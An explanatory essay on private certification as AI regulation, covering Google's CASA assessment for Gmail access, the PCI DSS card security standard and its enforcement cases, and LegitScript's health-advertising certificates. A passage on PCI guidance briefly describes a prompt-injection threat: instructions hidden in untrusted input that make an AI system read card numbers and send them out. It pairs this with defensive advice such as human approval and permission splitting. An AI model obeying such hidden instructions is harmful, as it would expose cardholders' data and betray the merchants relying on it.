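# Private certification by app stores, cloud hosts, ad networks and payment companies as a form of AI regulation

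## How a private certificate becomes a condition of doing business

Private certification is a form of regulation in which an outside firm, rather than a public authority, confirms that a company or its product meets a written standard. It gains force when the owner of a *chokepoint* requires it. A chokepoint is a channel that one or a few companies control and that a service can hardly operate without, such as an app store, a cloud host, an advertising network, a card network like Visa, or the interface through which other software opens a mailbox. The owner can refuse any service that lacks the required certificate. Services built on artificial intelligence (AI) reach their users through the same channels as other services, so these refusals can regulate AI even where no legislature has acted.

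An AI assistant that reads a person's Gmail messages and drafts replies needs Google's approval as well as the user's consent, because Google classes the permissions that open up a mailbox as "restricted". Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires any app that handles restricted data on a server to undergo a yearly security assessment by an outside assessor that Google has approved. This covers most AI assistants, since their models run in data centres. Without Google's verification, an app can take on only 100 users over its whole lifetime. After that, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google may disable its sign-in.

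Inbox Zero's *Enterprise AI Email Assistant* page advertises that the product has passed the CASA assessment. In *Never Received CASA Assessment Email*, a post on a Google developer forum, a developer describes a delay of more than two months. The assessment was the only item outstanding, and the emailed instructions for it never came. Email Unsubscriber, a tool for leaving mailing lists, served only Microsoft's mail users and labelled Gmail "Coming soon" until the assessor's letter reached Google. Neither of the last two developers describes an AI product, but the assessment requirement depends on access to mail, whether or not a model reads it.

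### Who does what

Several organizations are involved in a refusal like this. The App Defense Alliance, an industry group within the non-profit Linux Foundation, writes the standard, called the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA). Google, Meta and Microsoft back the group, and the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) identifies the Alliance's chair as a Meta employee and its vice chair as a Google employee. Google's *Security Assessment* page explains that the requirements build on a public checklist from OWASP, a community of security specialists.

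The assessors are commercial firms. In October 2025, the App Defense Alliance's *CASA Authorized Assessors* page listed nine, including KPMG and NCC Group, as the only firms allowed to do the assessments. The Alliance had stopped admitting new assessors while it moved to the Linux Foundation.

The developer pays for the assessment at a price agreed with the assessor, and Google charges nothing. In *CASA Assessment*, a forum post about two small add-on programs, Temple (2026) expected to pay at least $675 for each and considered recovering the money through a per-user charge. This is one developer's guess, and the sum would be trivial for an established company. The timing of the payment is a bigger problem than the amount. In *How should an early-stage Gmail client choose OAuth flow to pass verification*, Kein wanted to test demand for a new mail program before paying for an assessment, but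 found that a hand-picked list of test users was too small to settle the question.

Google decides which data require an assessment and whose assessment letters it accepts, and it acts when an app fails. If it rejects an app, the permissions the app requested stop working, though the developer can fix the fault and apply again. Google may also suspend access if a developer leaves a critical flaw unfixed for too long after an assessment.

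So the assessor only issues or withholds a letter, and Google decides who gets access. Either step can go wrong without the other. In early 2026 DeclutrMail, a service for cleaning up inboxes, spent over a month in Google's own review without hearing anything. Its developer, Thakkar (2026), wrote in *OAuth Data Access Verification* that this was "blocking our production launch". The outside assessment comes last, so a developer stuck in Google's review has not yet reached it.

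### Four kinds of check

The DeclutrMail case shows that a chokepoint company can ask for things other than a certificate. Press coverage tends to use words like "approval" and "verification" for four different checks, which differ greatly in who does the judging.

A *private certificate* is a statement by a non-government assessor that a company or product meets a written standard. One example is the letter that allowed Email Unsubscriber to access Gmail.

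A *self-declaration* is a company's own statement that it meets a rule or fits a category, with no outside check. In November 2026 Apple told developers that they must self-declare whether their apps offer dating, with real people or with AI companions, so that Apple can set the right age rating (Moon 2026, *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps*). Every developer has to answer by January 12, 2027 (Levytam 2026, *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*).

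In a *platform review*, the platform's own staff or software examines the service. In October 2026, Apple tightened its App Store rules against AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules to ensure it doesn't offer AI nudify apps*). Apple wrote that rule, and its reviewers decide whether an app breaks it.

A *government licence*, which is permission from a public authority, becomes relevant here when a private store checks for it. China requires providers of many public generative AI services to file with the state. This procedure is formally a filing, but it functions as a licence because a service that needs one cannot lawfully launch without it. In November 2026, Apple added a page to its developer site for compliance declarations on generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance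 filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Apple collects the paperwork but leaves the judgement to the state.

The last three of the four already cover what an AI product does, such as whether it plays a romantic partner, undresses people in photographs, or generates content for the Chinese public at all. Private certificates barely cover this, if at all. As of December 2026, no app store, advertising network or card network publicly requires an outside assessor's certificate of how an AI model behaves, for instance whether it gives dangerous medical advice or obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. Microsoft comes closest, with an assurance rule for some of its AI suppliers. The Linux Foundation said in May 2026 that the App Defense Alliance was developing an assessment for AI applications, which it described as security work. Even a finished standard would bind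 nobody until a platform made it a condition of access.

Private certification of AI behaviour as a condition of using an app store, cloud host, ad network or payment service is therefore still mostly an idea. The certification processes it would need already exist, and AI companies go through them for other reasons, mainly data security.

### Why a private rule can act like law

Google's rule on mailbox access works much like a law, in that Google publishes it in advance, applies it to a whole class of businesses, and backs it with a sanction. But the rule rests on contract. In *Corporate Gatekeepers on the Internet*, a short essay on how internet companies police counterfeit goods, Tusikov points out that these companies' terms of use incorporate public law and add the companies' own rules, and that the companies can find and punish a breach without a court order. They can also rewrite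 the terms quickly, and users often notice only when something stops working. The companies cannot fine or imprison anyone. They can only stop dealing with them, and whether that matters depends on the channel.

Legal scholars had a theory of this kind of power well before app stores existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit a wrong nor profit from it but could have prevented it. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases where they could prevent it by withholding cooperation, as when an accountant declines to sign false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four tests for imposing it. The misconduct must be serious and of a kind that ordinary penalties cannot deter. The gatekeeper must have too little private incentive to stop it, be able to stop it reliably even when the wrongdoer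 would prefer to go elsewhere, and be able to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman proposed tests for when the law should impose a duty on a gatekeeper. The second is that the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reason to act on its own. Reversing that test and keeping the others gives the conditions under which a private rule can work without a legal duty. The gatekeeper must have sufficient reason to enforce the rule, its channel must have few alternatives, and it must be able to detect violations at low cost.

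The first factor is whether a business has alternatives, because a refusal means little if the business can easily go elsewhere. Natasha Tusikov, whose book *Chokepoints* (2016) gave the subject its usual name, studied how payment companies cut off websites accused of selling counterfeits. Her chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* argues that payment firms are especially powerful because a site that loses Visa, MasterCard and PayPal struggles to replace them. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) contrasts dominant platforms with auditors. Auditors have less power because a company that dislikes their verdict can hire another auditor, whereas a company shut out by a dominant platform has nowhere comparable to go. By this measure, Gmail is a limited chokepoint. Developers can't avoid verification by switching from Google's own interface to the older IMAP mail protocol, since Google requires it there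 too. But Email Unsubscriber kept serving Outlook users in the meantime, so the refusal cut it off from one large group of customers, not the whole market.

The certificate is most useful for detection. Kraakman distinguished, among other roles, between bouncers, who turn people away on some simple ground, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch over its conduct. Chaperoning thousands of developers would be prohibitively expensive. A certificate lets Google do much of the job as a bouncer, because the assessor inspects the app at the developer's expense and Google only checks for a valid letter. This saves money, but a platform that only checks certificates can enforce only the requirements they cover. Bannerman (2019), in a review of *Chokepoints*, notes that online marketplaces lack the expertise to tell every counterfeit from a lawful product, and so remove some legitimate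 sellers.

Of the three, the gatekeeper's reason to enforce is the hardest to take for granted. Companies prefer to keep paying customers, and the payment firms Tusikov describes were reluctant at first. Bannerman reports that they changed their minds after the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges. Drawing on 90 interviews, Tusikov traced eight informal agreements under which internet companies took on enforcement for trademark and copyright owners. Some of these put into effect controversial parts of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a United States bill that had failed amid mass protest. Tusikov concludes in *Internet Firms as Global Regulators* that American, British and European Commission officials played a central role in pressing the companies to sign. Van Loo describes agencies applying such pressure openly, through orders and guidance that make large firms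 police their business partners. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required Google to bind its service providers by contract to privacy safeguards. A rule that appears private may therefore result from a government's threat or order.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. In counterfeiting cases, a brand owner such as Gucci or Nike looks for the fakes, sends in the evidence and keeps pressing the payment company to act, so the company has to detect little itself. Most of the harms people fear from AI models have no such complainant. A user who gets subtly bad advice may never know it, and no brand owner is searching on that user's behalf. An AI rule enforced at a chokepoint would need a good test to replace the complainant, and some other source of pressure. Without them, it would probably end up covering whatever is easy to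 examine, which at present means security controls.

Tusikov's other warning does apply here. PayPal threatened to stop serving companies that offer virtual private networks, which hide a user's web traffic, because customers could use them to reach pirated films. People under authoritarian governments also use these networks to avoid surveillance. To protect itself, PayPal had in effect decided which lawful technology could be sold online. Kraakman included such harm to innocent third parties in his framework, but a private company has no obligation to consider it.

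### Six questions to ask of any such rule

Certification schemes that look alike can differ in ways that matter greatly to the companies they cover. Six questions identify most of these differences.

1. What does the assessor or reviewer examine? CASA concerns how an app stores, protects and deletes data. An assistant could pass it and still write misleading replies.
2. Whom does the rule reach? Google exempts personal projects, apps still in testing and tools that an organisation builds for its own staff, so a company can run an unassessed assistant on its own employees' mail.
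3. Who pays? A cost that falls on the applicant weighs most on the smallest firms, and an assessor who takes the applicant's money has a reason to keep the applicant happy.
4. What is the sanction? It may be a warning, a cap on users, suspension or *delisting*, meaning removal from the channel or refusal to admit a service to it.
5. Who can change the rule, and how fast? Parliaments have to debate and publish. A platform can edit a web page, and if the standard comes from an industry body, that body's members can shift the requirement without the platform changing a word of its own terms.
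6. Who hears an appeal? A developer whom Google rejects corrects the application and sends it back to Google. Statutes such as the European Union's AI Act put public authorities and courts behind their duties, whereas under a private rule the company that made the decision is often also the first and only place to contest it.

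## The payment card industry's security standard

Any business that takes card payments, from a restaurant to a company selling chatbot subscriptions, has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private set of rules for protecting card data. The first version dates from 2004, so the standard has a much longer record than Google's mailbox rule, including evidence of how many companies comply and what happens when a merchant fights a penalty.

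### From the card networks down to the shop

A *card network* is a company such as Visa or Mastercard that sets the rules under which banks handle card payments. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa formed the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to manage the standard (PCI SSC, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006). The council writes the standard and approves assessors, but it "is not involved with the enforcement" of the standard, as it said in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* after Verizon reported falling compliance in 2018.

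Each card network enforces the standard separately, through banks. A network usually has a contract with the shop's *acquiring bank*, which processes the shop's card payments and answers to the network for them, but not with the shop itself. If the shop breaks the standard, the network charges the bank. The bank protects itself with an indemnity, a clause in its contract with the shop that obliges the shop to repay whatever the network charges. The networks impose other rules through the same contracts, including their rules on sexual content.

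TrustAtlas' *PCI DSS* explains that how a merchant proves compliance depends on how many card payments it takes. Visa's top level starts at six million Visa transactions a year, and merchants at that level need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by an outside assessor whom they pay. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about themselves, so the standard relies on private certification mainly for the biggest merchants. More than 8 million American merchants accepted Visa and MasterCard in 2010, according to a lawyer's figure in *Park City Eatery Balks at Credit Card Fines in Rare Court Fight*, which is too many for assessors to realistically visit. Google, by contrast, asks even a one-person developer for an outside assessment.

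The council can also change what merchants must do. Version 4.0 of the standard added 64 new requirements (Bloomfield, 2025, *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council*). The last of them took effect on April 1, 2025, after several grace periods (McDermott Will & Emery, *New PCI DSS 4.0 Credit Card Compliance Requirements Effective April 1, 2025*). That January, the council dropped two of the new requirements, both about malicious scripts on payment pages, from the questionnaire for online shops that leave card handling to another company. These shops must now confirm instead that their sites are not open to script attacks, and many small shops would struggle to check this.

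### How a penalty reaches the merchant

Hackers broke into the payment systems of Genesco, a Nashville retailer. About six months later, Visa fined Genesco's two acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, $5,000 each, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach*. At the beginning of 2013, Visa billed the two banks about $13.3 million. Nearly all of it was compensation to the banks that had issued the affected cards for fraud losses and the cost of replacing cards.

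The acquiring banks then used their indemnities to charge Genesco. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2013) put the bill at $13,298,900.16. The banks took the money directly from Genesco's merchant accounts, according to Digital Transactions' *Retailer Genesco Sues Visa To Recover $13 Million in Disputed PCI Fines*.

Genesco therefore had to pay before it could dispute the charges. In March 2013 it sued Visa in a federal court in Tennessee, possibly the first retailer to sue a card network over the standard. It argued mainly that Visa had broken its own rules. Genesco said those rules made a bank owe the money only if the merchant's breach of the standard had let the thieves in and the thieves had compromised at least 10,000 accounts. It maintained that neither condition held and that it had always complied with the standard. The dispute appears to have ended in 2016 with a settlement worth about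 $9 million to Genesco. If so, the retailer recovered roughly two-thirds of the money three years after suing, and no court decided whether Visa's charges were lawful.

Cisero's, an Italian restaurant in Park City, Utah, had far fewer resources for a dispute. In March 2008 Visa told U.S. Bank that poor handling of card data there had exposed more than 8,000 accounts, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Processor and Bank After Alleged Breach*. Visa and MasterCard had identified Cisero's as the common link among the cards that thieves were using. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, the owners said in a court filing that two forensic reviews found no sign of a breach. But a merchant can break the standard without losing any data, and the networks fined U.S. Bank because, they said, the restaurant's system stored unencrypted card details.

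The fines came to about $90,000, according to Finextra's *PCI security standards in the dock*. American Banker's *Industry Eying Cisero's PCI Suit Against Elavon* reported that the owners, Stephen and Cissy McComb, said $10,000 had disappeared from their business account without their knowledge. U.S. Bank's parent company then sued them for $82,692.

The McCombs countersued. They said that they couldn't have negotiated the contract, that merchants couldn't see Visa's rules when they signed it, and that PCI DSS had not yet been adopted. They also complained that Elavon, the bank's payment processor, had accepted the fines without giving them a chance to object. The bank denied liability. By January 2012 the judge had not ruled, according to NACS's *Eatery Fights Credit Card Fines in Court*, and no later ruling seems to have attracted coverage. Banks have little reason to sue merchants when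 they can simply deduct the money, and a restaurant industry official quoted in the article said that they rarely do. The official said that this suit had given Cisero's its chance to demand proof.

Larger merchants can bargain. After thieves stole its customers' card data in 2013, the retailer Target agreed to reimburse Visa's card issuers up to $67 million, according to Reuters' *Target reaches $67 million agreement with Visa over data breach* (2015). A $19 million deal with MasterCard had collapsed three months earlier because too few banks accepted it.

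The general counsel of the National Retail Federation, a trade group, told reporters covering the Cisero's case that many merchants suspected the standard of being "a near scam wrapped in good intentions". Retailers are not neutral, since they pay these bills. The banks that replace stolen cards also lose money, and someone has to bear that loss. The merchants' stronger complaint is that the network that writes the penalty rules also decides whether someone has broken them, and the merchant has no part in that decision.

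### Three states that wrote the standard into law

Minnesota, Nevada and Washington each gave parts of this private system the force of law. Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act (2007) adopts one of the standard's rules, without naming the standard, by banning merchants from keeping security codes, PINs and full magnetic-stripe data after a payment goes through. A merchant that keeps this data and then suffers a breach owes the card-issuing banks their costs, and the banks can sue it directly rather than relying on the card network to collect.

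Nevada went further in 2009 with a statute that requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. When the council added 64 requirements in version 4.0, it therefore changed the legal duties of Nevada businesses without a vote by the legislature. A business that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless it was grossly negligent or did wrong on purpose.

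Washington's 2010 law applies to payment processors and to businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year. Those that fail to take reasonable care must pay banks for reissuing cards. A company escapes this liability if an assessor validated its compliance within the year before the breach, and the statute makes that assessment "nonrevocable". Under the card networks' contracts, an investigator can conclude after a breach that the merchant had not complied, but the earlier assessment still counts under Washington's law.

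These defences apply to lawsuits but don't cancel the merchant's promise to its acquiring bank, so a company with a good defence in court may still have to pay the network's charge.

### How many companies stay compliant

The best-known figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) uses interim assessments, carried out several months before the official yearly one. Nearly all the companies in the data had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures mostly show whether companies keep up their security between inspections.

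| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Verizon attributes part of the 2023 fall to the work of moving to version 4.0. The sample was also small. Verizon's 2023 percentages for the standard's 12 main requirements are all consistent with a sample of 63 companies, in which case 14.3% would be nine companies. The 2022 percentages are consistent with a sample of 34, so some of the drop could be chance.

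The last column is less alarming. The average company in 2023 lacked fewer than one control in twenty, a smaller gap than in 2019, even though the share of companies with every control in place was twice as large in 2019. Most companies that fail do so narrowly. The controls they lack can still matter, though. The weakest area in 2023 was regular security testing, which only 47.6% of companies had fully in place.

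In these figures, "full compliance" means that a company that brings in assessors complied fully at one mid-year check. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) gives the 32.4% figure as the share of organisations that comply, which is too broad because the figure doesn't show how well the millions of shops that answer a questionnaire comply.

### Whether compliance prevents breaches

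The same 2025 paper cites studies that found the standard reduces card fraud. This is plausible, since thieves can't steal a security code that the shop never stored. It is harder to know how much of the reduction comes from the standard, because a company that takes security seriously is likely to comply and also to avoid breaches for other reasons.

A proper test of the standard would compare breach rates among similar merchants with and without full compliance. Its defenders often argue instead that investigators seldom find a breached company fully compliant on the day of the theft. That is limited evidence, because if most companies have at least one control out of place in any given month, most breached companies will too, whether or not the missing control let anyone in. The finding also helps decide who pays, so it is not a neutral measurement.

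A PCI certificate guarantees little about a particular company's security. Target's chief executive said the company had obtained its certification in September 2013, about two months before thieves began collecting card data from its tills. Verizon itself has written that an assessment shows only that a company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment", and only for the sites and systems the assessor sampled, as Digital Transactions reported. The standard still probably makes card theft harder overall.

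### AI in payment systems

The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. Revilla, who founded an open-source payment software project, points out that it contains nothing on *AI agents*, meaning software driven by an AI model that takes actions for a user. The standard still applies to them if they touch card data. TrustAtlas notes that an AI supplier falls under it when card numbers appear in prompts, outputs or training data. A customer typing a card number into a support chatbot can be enough to raise the question of whether the standard applies. Microsoft asks all suppliers that handle card data, including AI suppliers, for evidence of PCI compliance.

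In March 2025 the council responded to AI by issuing advice to its own assessors, who may now use AI to review documents and draft reports. According to PCI SSC's *New Guidance*, the aim is to cut manual work, though the council warns of false positives and wrong assumptions. A human assessor remains responsible for the result.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles* followed that September with advice for merchants. It sorts its principles into "must", "should not", "should" and "may". The only "must" adds no new duty, since it requires companies to deploy AI in line with the PCI standards that already apply. Companies should not trust an AI system with cryptographic keys, or with any role that requires someone to accept formal responsibility, because an AI system can't accept it. The council also suggests that companies treat an AI system as a possible "malicious insider" when they rehearse for attacks.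 But it allows AI some independence, such as isolating part of a network during an attack before a human approves.

The fullest advice came in October 2026 with *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* that the council advises against combining access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with the outside world and unrestricted input from strangers in one AI system. An attacker could hide an instruction in the input that makes the system read card numbers and send them out. Where a job needs all three, the council recommends splitting it among agents with different permissions. It also wants explicit human approval for anything an agent does with unencrypted card data, and adversarial tests of the safeguards before a company relies on them.

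This is close to a test of how an AI system behaves, at least under attack. But according to the council's press release, carried in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), the guidance creates no mandatory requirements, and the existing standard prevails wherever the two differ. A merchant that ignores the guidance risks a penalty only if it also breaks a rule in the standard.

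Some people would like AI safety to copy the payments model more directly. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026), a trade press article about proposals for common safety standards among AI developers, argues that standards become useful once they turn broad aims into technical requirements, shared tests and evidence. Permissions and human approvals are well suited to this approach. But most AI harms lack a complainant like the banks, which add up fraudulent card charges that investigators can often trace to a single shop.

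The council already has the means to make its advice on AI that handles card data mandatory. It could add the human-approval rule to the next version of PCI DSS. Merchants' contracts with acquiring banks would then require them to follow the rule, and so would Nevada law.

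## LegitScript and the right to advertise medicines online

Merchants follow the card security standard because their contracts with banks require it. For online medicine, the contract is with the advertising platform, and the certificate usually comes from LegitScript, a private company in Portland, Oregon. LegitScript checks whether online pharmacies, telemedicine clinics and addiction treatment centres operate legally. By September 2026, more than 10,000 websites had obtained its certificate (Rijo, 2026, *LegitScript tops 10,000 certified websites as health ad gatekeeper*). LegitScript's *Advertise Your Healthcare Services with Confidence* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn, Netflix, Nextdoor, Yahoo, Visa and Mastercard among the companies that rely on it.

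It is less clear how strictly the card networks require the certificate. LegitScript (2025) described certification as "included within the approval process" for card-not-present sales (online or by phone). On its certification page, LegitScript claims only that Visa and Mastercard recognise the certificate and that this speeds up approval, so the networks may also accept other evidence. A pharmacy can find patients without Google ads, but it would struggle to sell online without taking cards. Payment companies also refer merchants to LegitScript, and the number doing so grew by 160%, according to LegitScript's *Press* page in November 2026.

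### The $500 million forfeiture

Americans usually cannot legally import medicines, even for their own use, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has not approved the foreign versions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales* reports that Google knew as early as 2003 that Canadian pharmacies generally broke the law by shipping prescription drugs to the United States. Google blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but kept selling ads to the Canadian ones, and until 2009 its staff helped some of them improve their ads and websites. Google also knew that many of these pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation, without a valid prescription from a doctor treating the patient, and that many charged extra for this.

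The case began with a fraud suspect who advertised illegal drug sales through Google while a fugitive in Mexico. After his capture he told investigators how he had done it, and the government set up undercover websites to try the same thing.

In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million, which covered both its revenue from the Canadian pharmacies' ads and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. Google therefore lost more than it had earned from the ads. It said that in hindsight it should not have allowed them, according to *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011).

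In 2009, after learning of the investigation, Google had begun to require a certificate from a programme run by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents the state boards that license American pharmacists. The programme inspected pharmacies in person and did not certify Canadian ones. Orrick's *Google's $500 Million Pharmaceutical Advertising Settlement* (2011), a law firm's analysis, notes that the settlement then obliged Google to keep requiring this certificate.

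LegitScript's lawyers, Pallanch and Petrova (2025), explained to the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* why prosecutors sometimes go after search engines instead of the pharmacies. Unlike a search engine, a rogue pharmacy can close its website and reopen at another address. This is close to the situation in which Kraakman thought the law should put a duty on a gatekeeper. Ordinary penalties could not reach the sellers, and Google, which earned money from the ads, had too little reason to stop them.

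LegitScript became the certifier through Google's own later choices, not through the settlement. Google's *Prescription drug services* policy now names both LegitScript and NABP as examples of accreditors. The certificate an advertiser needs depends on the country and the type of business.

### What LegitScript checks

LegitScript publishes nine standards. The basic one requires a business to hold the right licences both where it prescribes or dispenses and where the patient lives. The business must also obey the law generally, and its website must not help anyone obtain medicines that the local regulator has not approved.

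Applicants must disclose ten years of legal history, including settled lawsuits. Recent or repeated disciplinary sanctions, or warning letters from a regulator, disqualify them. LegitScript may also disqualify an applicant, in its "sole discretion", for "prior offenses or other bad acts". It has the same discretion to decide whether an applicant has supplied full and accurate information, and it can object to any business practice that poses a risk to its own reputation. Applicants can correct problems during the review without penalty, but they cannot predict from the standards how LegitScript will treat an old offence.

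The rules on affiliates and partners reach furthest beyond the applicant. An affiliate is anyone with a past, current or expected commercial or professional relationship with the applicant, including medical staff, and all affiliates must operate legally and comply with the standards. If a doctor works for two telemedicine brands, a compliance problem at one could therefore affect the other's certification. Partners that are essential to a patient's care, such as the pharmacy that fills a clinic's prescriptions, generally need a certificate from LegitScript or another recognised body. They therefore have a reason to apply even if they never buy an ad.

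Each certificate covers one website. LegitScript charges $975 per application, which it keeps if it refuses the certificate, and $2,150 a year after approval. A company with three websites would pay $9,375 in the first year and $6,450 in each later year. For another $2,500 per application, LegitScript will start its review within two business days. Non-profit organisations get no discount. Applicants must disclose every domain they run but can choose which ones to certify.

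Applicants pay LegitScript, which gives it a reason to be lenient, a problem that researchers have documented among paid assessors elsewhere. But LegitScript also sells services to the platforms, which its lawyers describe as its customers, and it would lose their trust if it certified a string of rogue pharmacies.

LegitScript continues to monitor businesses after approving them. According to Rijo, it checks their licences, online presence, changes in operations and any action by regulators. LegitScript has not disclosed how many websites lose their certificates, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly it monitors them. It can also revoke a certificate if a business's advertising apparently violates any platform's terms, so a clinic that breaks TikTok's rules could lose the certificate it needs to advertise on Google.

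Even a certified business must apply to Google, which makes its own decision. If Google refuses, the business can fix the problem and reapply, or reply to the rejection email to explain why it thinks Google is wrong. Google gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account under this policy.

### How the rule spreads from country to country

Google allows ads for prescription drug services only in a list of just over 30 countries and territories. Adding one to the list therefore opens that market to advertisers who meet Google's conditions.

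India joined in April 2026. Online pharmacies that want to advertise prescription drug services there must get LegitScript's certificate and then apply to Google (Google, 2026). They may promote the service, but they cannot promote prescription drugs in their ads or on the pages the ads lead to. A day after Google posted its notice, LegitScript announced that telemedicine providers in New Zealand would also become eligible, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026).

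Both countries already regulate the people who supply medicines. In India, state authorities license pharmacies, and the law requires a doctor's prescription for many drugs. The government drafted rules for registering online pharmacies in 2018 but left them unfinished for years. Much of LegitScript's review confirms that an Indian pharmacy has the licences Indian law requires. It adds a check of the owners' history, partners and advertising, which matters more for a website that can sell nationwide than for a local shop.

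In New Zealand, professional councils register doctors and other prescribers. The Medicines Amendment Act 2025 extended the prescribing rights of nurse practitioners and pharmacists, which widened the group that can lawfully treat patients remotely. A telemedicine service that employs these prescribers still needs a certificate from LegitScript, a company in Oregon, before it can advertise on Google.

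Google doesn't insist on a private certificate everywhere. PPC Land's history of the policy shows that the conditions vary:

| Country | Service | What Google accepts |
|---|---|---|
| France (2023) | Telemedicine | LegitScript |
| South Africa (2024) | Telemedicine | LegitScript |
| Belgium (2024) | Online pharmacies | Registration with the national medicines agency |
| Australia (2024) | Online pharmacies | LegitScript or, in some states, registration with the regulator |
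| Japan (2025) | Online pharmacies | LegitScript, or a pharmacy licence with registration at the health ministry |
| United Kingdom (2025) | Telemedicine | LegitScript |
| Singapore (2025) | Telemedicine | Compliance with the Healthcare Services Act |
| India (2026) | Online pharmacies | LegitScript |
| New Zealand (2026) | Telemedicine | LegitScript |

In Belgium, Japan and Singapore, Google relies on the state's own system. It could have accepted Indian pharmacy licences in the same way, but it didn't explain in its notice why it had not. India's lack of a dedicated register for online pharmacies may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because Google still requires LegitScript's certificate from telemedicine providers in Britain, which has public regulators for both pharmacies and clinics.

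Since January 2026, companies that buy ad space through Authorized Buyers, Google's automated exchange, have been able to promote prescription drugs without Google's certification. Advertisers that buy directly through Google Ads still need it.

### PharmacyChecker's lawsuits

PharmacyChecker, a New York company, vetted pharmacies for Google before LegitScript did. It runs a website that compares drug prices at online pharmacies it has accredited, most of them outside the United States. LegitScript has told a court that Google ended a contract with PharmacyChecker after the $500 million forfeiture, which partly concerned ads for pharmacies that PharmacyChecker had approved. Judge Simon (2026) recounts this allegation in *PharmacyChecker.com LLC v. LegitScript LLC* without ruling on it. Google had already turned to NABP's certificate in 2009, so the relationship may have worsened while the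 investigation was still under way.

In August 2019 PharmacyChecker sued LegitScript, NABP and three other industry groups in a federal court in New York. It alleged a group boycott, which is an agreement to shut a rival out of the market and is illegal under the Sherman Act. According to Judge Bea's 2025 appeal court opinion in *PharmacyChecker.com LLC v. LegitScript LLC*, PharmacyChecker alleged that the defendants published articles disparaging it, put it on a list of "Not Recommended Sites" and created a ".pharmacy" web domain that it presumably could not use. It also alleged that one defendant got Microsoft to show a warning when users clicked on PharmacyChecker in Microsoft's search results. Twigger, in *When the Platform Goes Dark*, a legal podcast, adds the allegation that NABP reached private agreements with Google and Bing to build its list into their search rankings.

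The lawsuit therefore concerns lists and search results more than Google's advertising certificate, though all three disadvantage sites that send Americans to foreign pharmacies. PharmacyChecker also sued NABP for false advertising.

The New York court had no jurisdiction over LegitScript, an Oregon company, so the claim against it moved to Portland. The two courts then issued a series of rulings, nearly all on preliminary questions:

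| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | New York | Refuses to dismiss the antitrust claim |
| July 2022 | Oregon | Refuses to dismiss the claim against LegitScript |
| September 2022 | New York | Dismisses NABP's counterclaims |
| March 2023 | New York | Rejects the antitrust claim against the industry groups |
| January 2024 | Oregon | Lets the claim against LegitScript go ahead |
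| March 2024 | New York | Lets the false advertising claim against NABP go ahead |
| May 2025 | Ninth Circuit | Upholds the Oregon ruling of January 2024 |
| September 2025 | New York | Penalises PharmacyChecker for losing data |
| October 2025 | Supreme Court | Declines to hear LegitScript's appeal |
| January 2026 | Oregon | Dismisses LegitScript's counterclaims, but lets it try again |

The main dispute has been over whether PharmacyChecker may bring an antitrust case. American law lets anyone whose business suffers from an antitrust violation sue for three times the damage, but courts require the injury to be of a kind the law aims to prevent. The defendants argued that PharmacyChecker had suffered no such injury because it helped Americans break the law. About 56% of its revenue between 2015 and 2021 came from people in the United States clicking on links to foreign pharmacies. In March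 2023 the New York court agreed with the defendants, finding the business "completely or almost completely geared towards facilitating illegality". It also refused to let PharmacyChecker appeal before the rest of the case finished.

Judge Simon in Oregon looked at the same evidence and reached the opposite result. LegitScript had not identified any law that PharmacyChecker had broken, or any agency that had even threatened it. He found that, at most, some American visitors had imported drugs illegally and the website had made this easier.

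The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western states, upheld his decision on broader grounds. It held that even a business built by unlawful means can sue over an antitrust violation. It relied partly on a 1951 Supreme Court case that allowed a liquor wholesaler to sue its suppliers for conspiring against it, even if the wholesaler had fixed prices itself. The reasoning is that private lawsuits deter antitrust violations, and a plaintiff that has broken the law can still be punished separately. The court did not decide whether PharmacyChecker could recover damages for any part of its business that later proves illegal.

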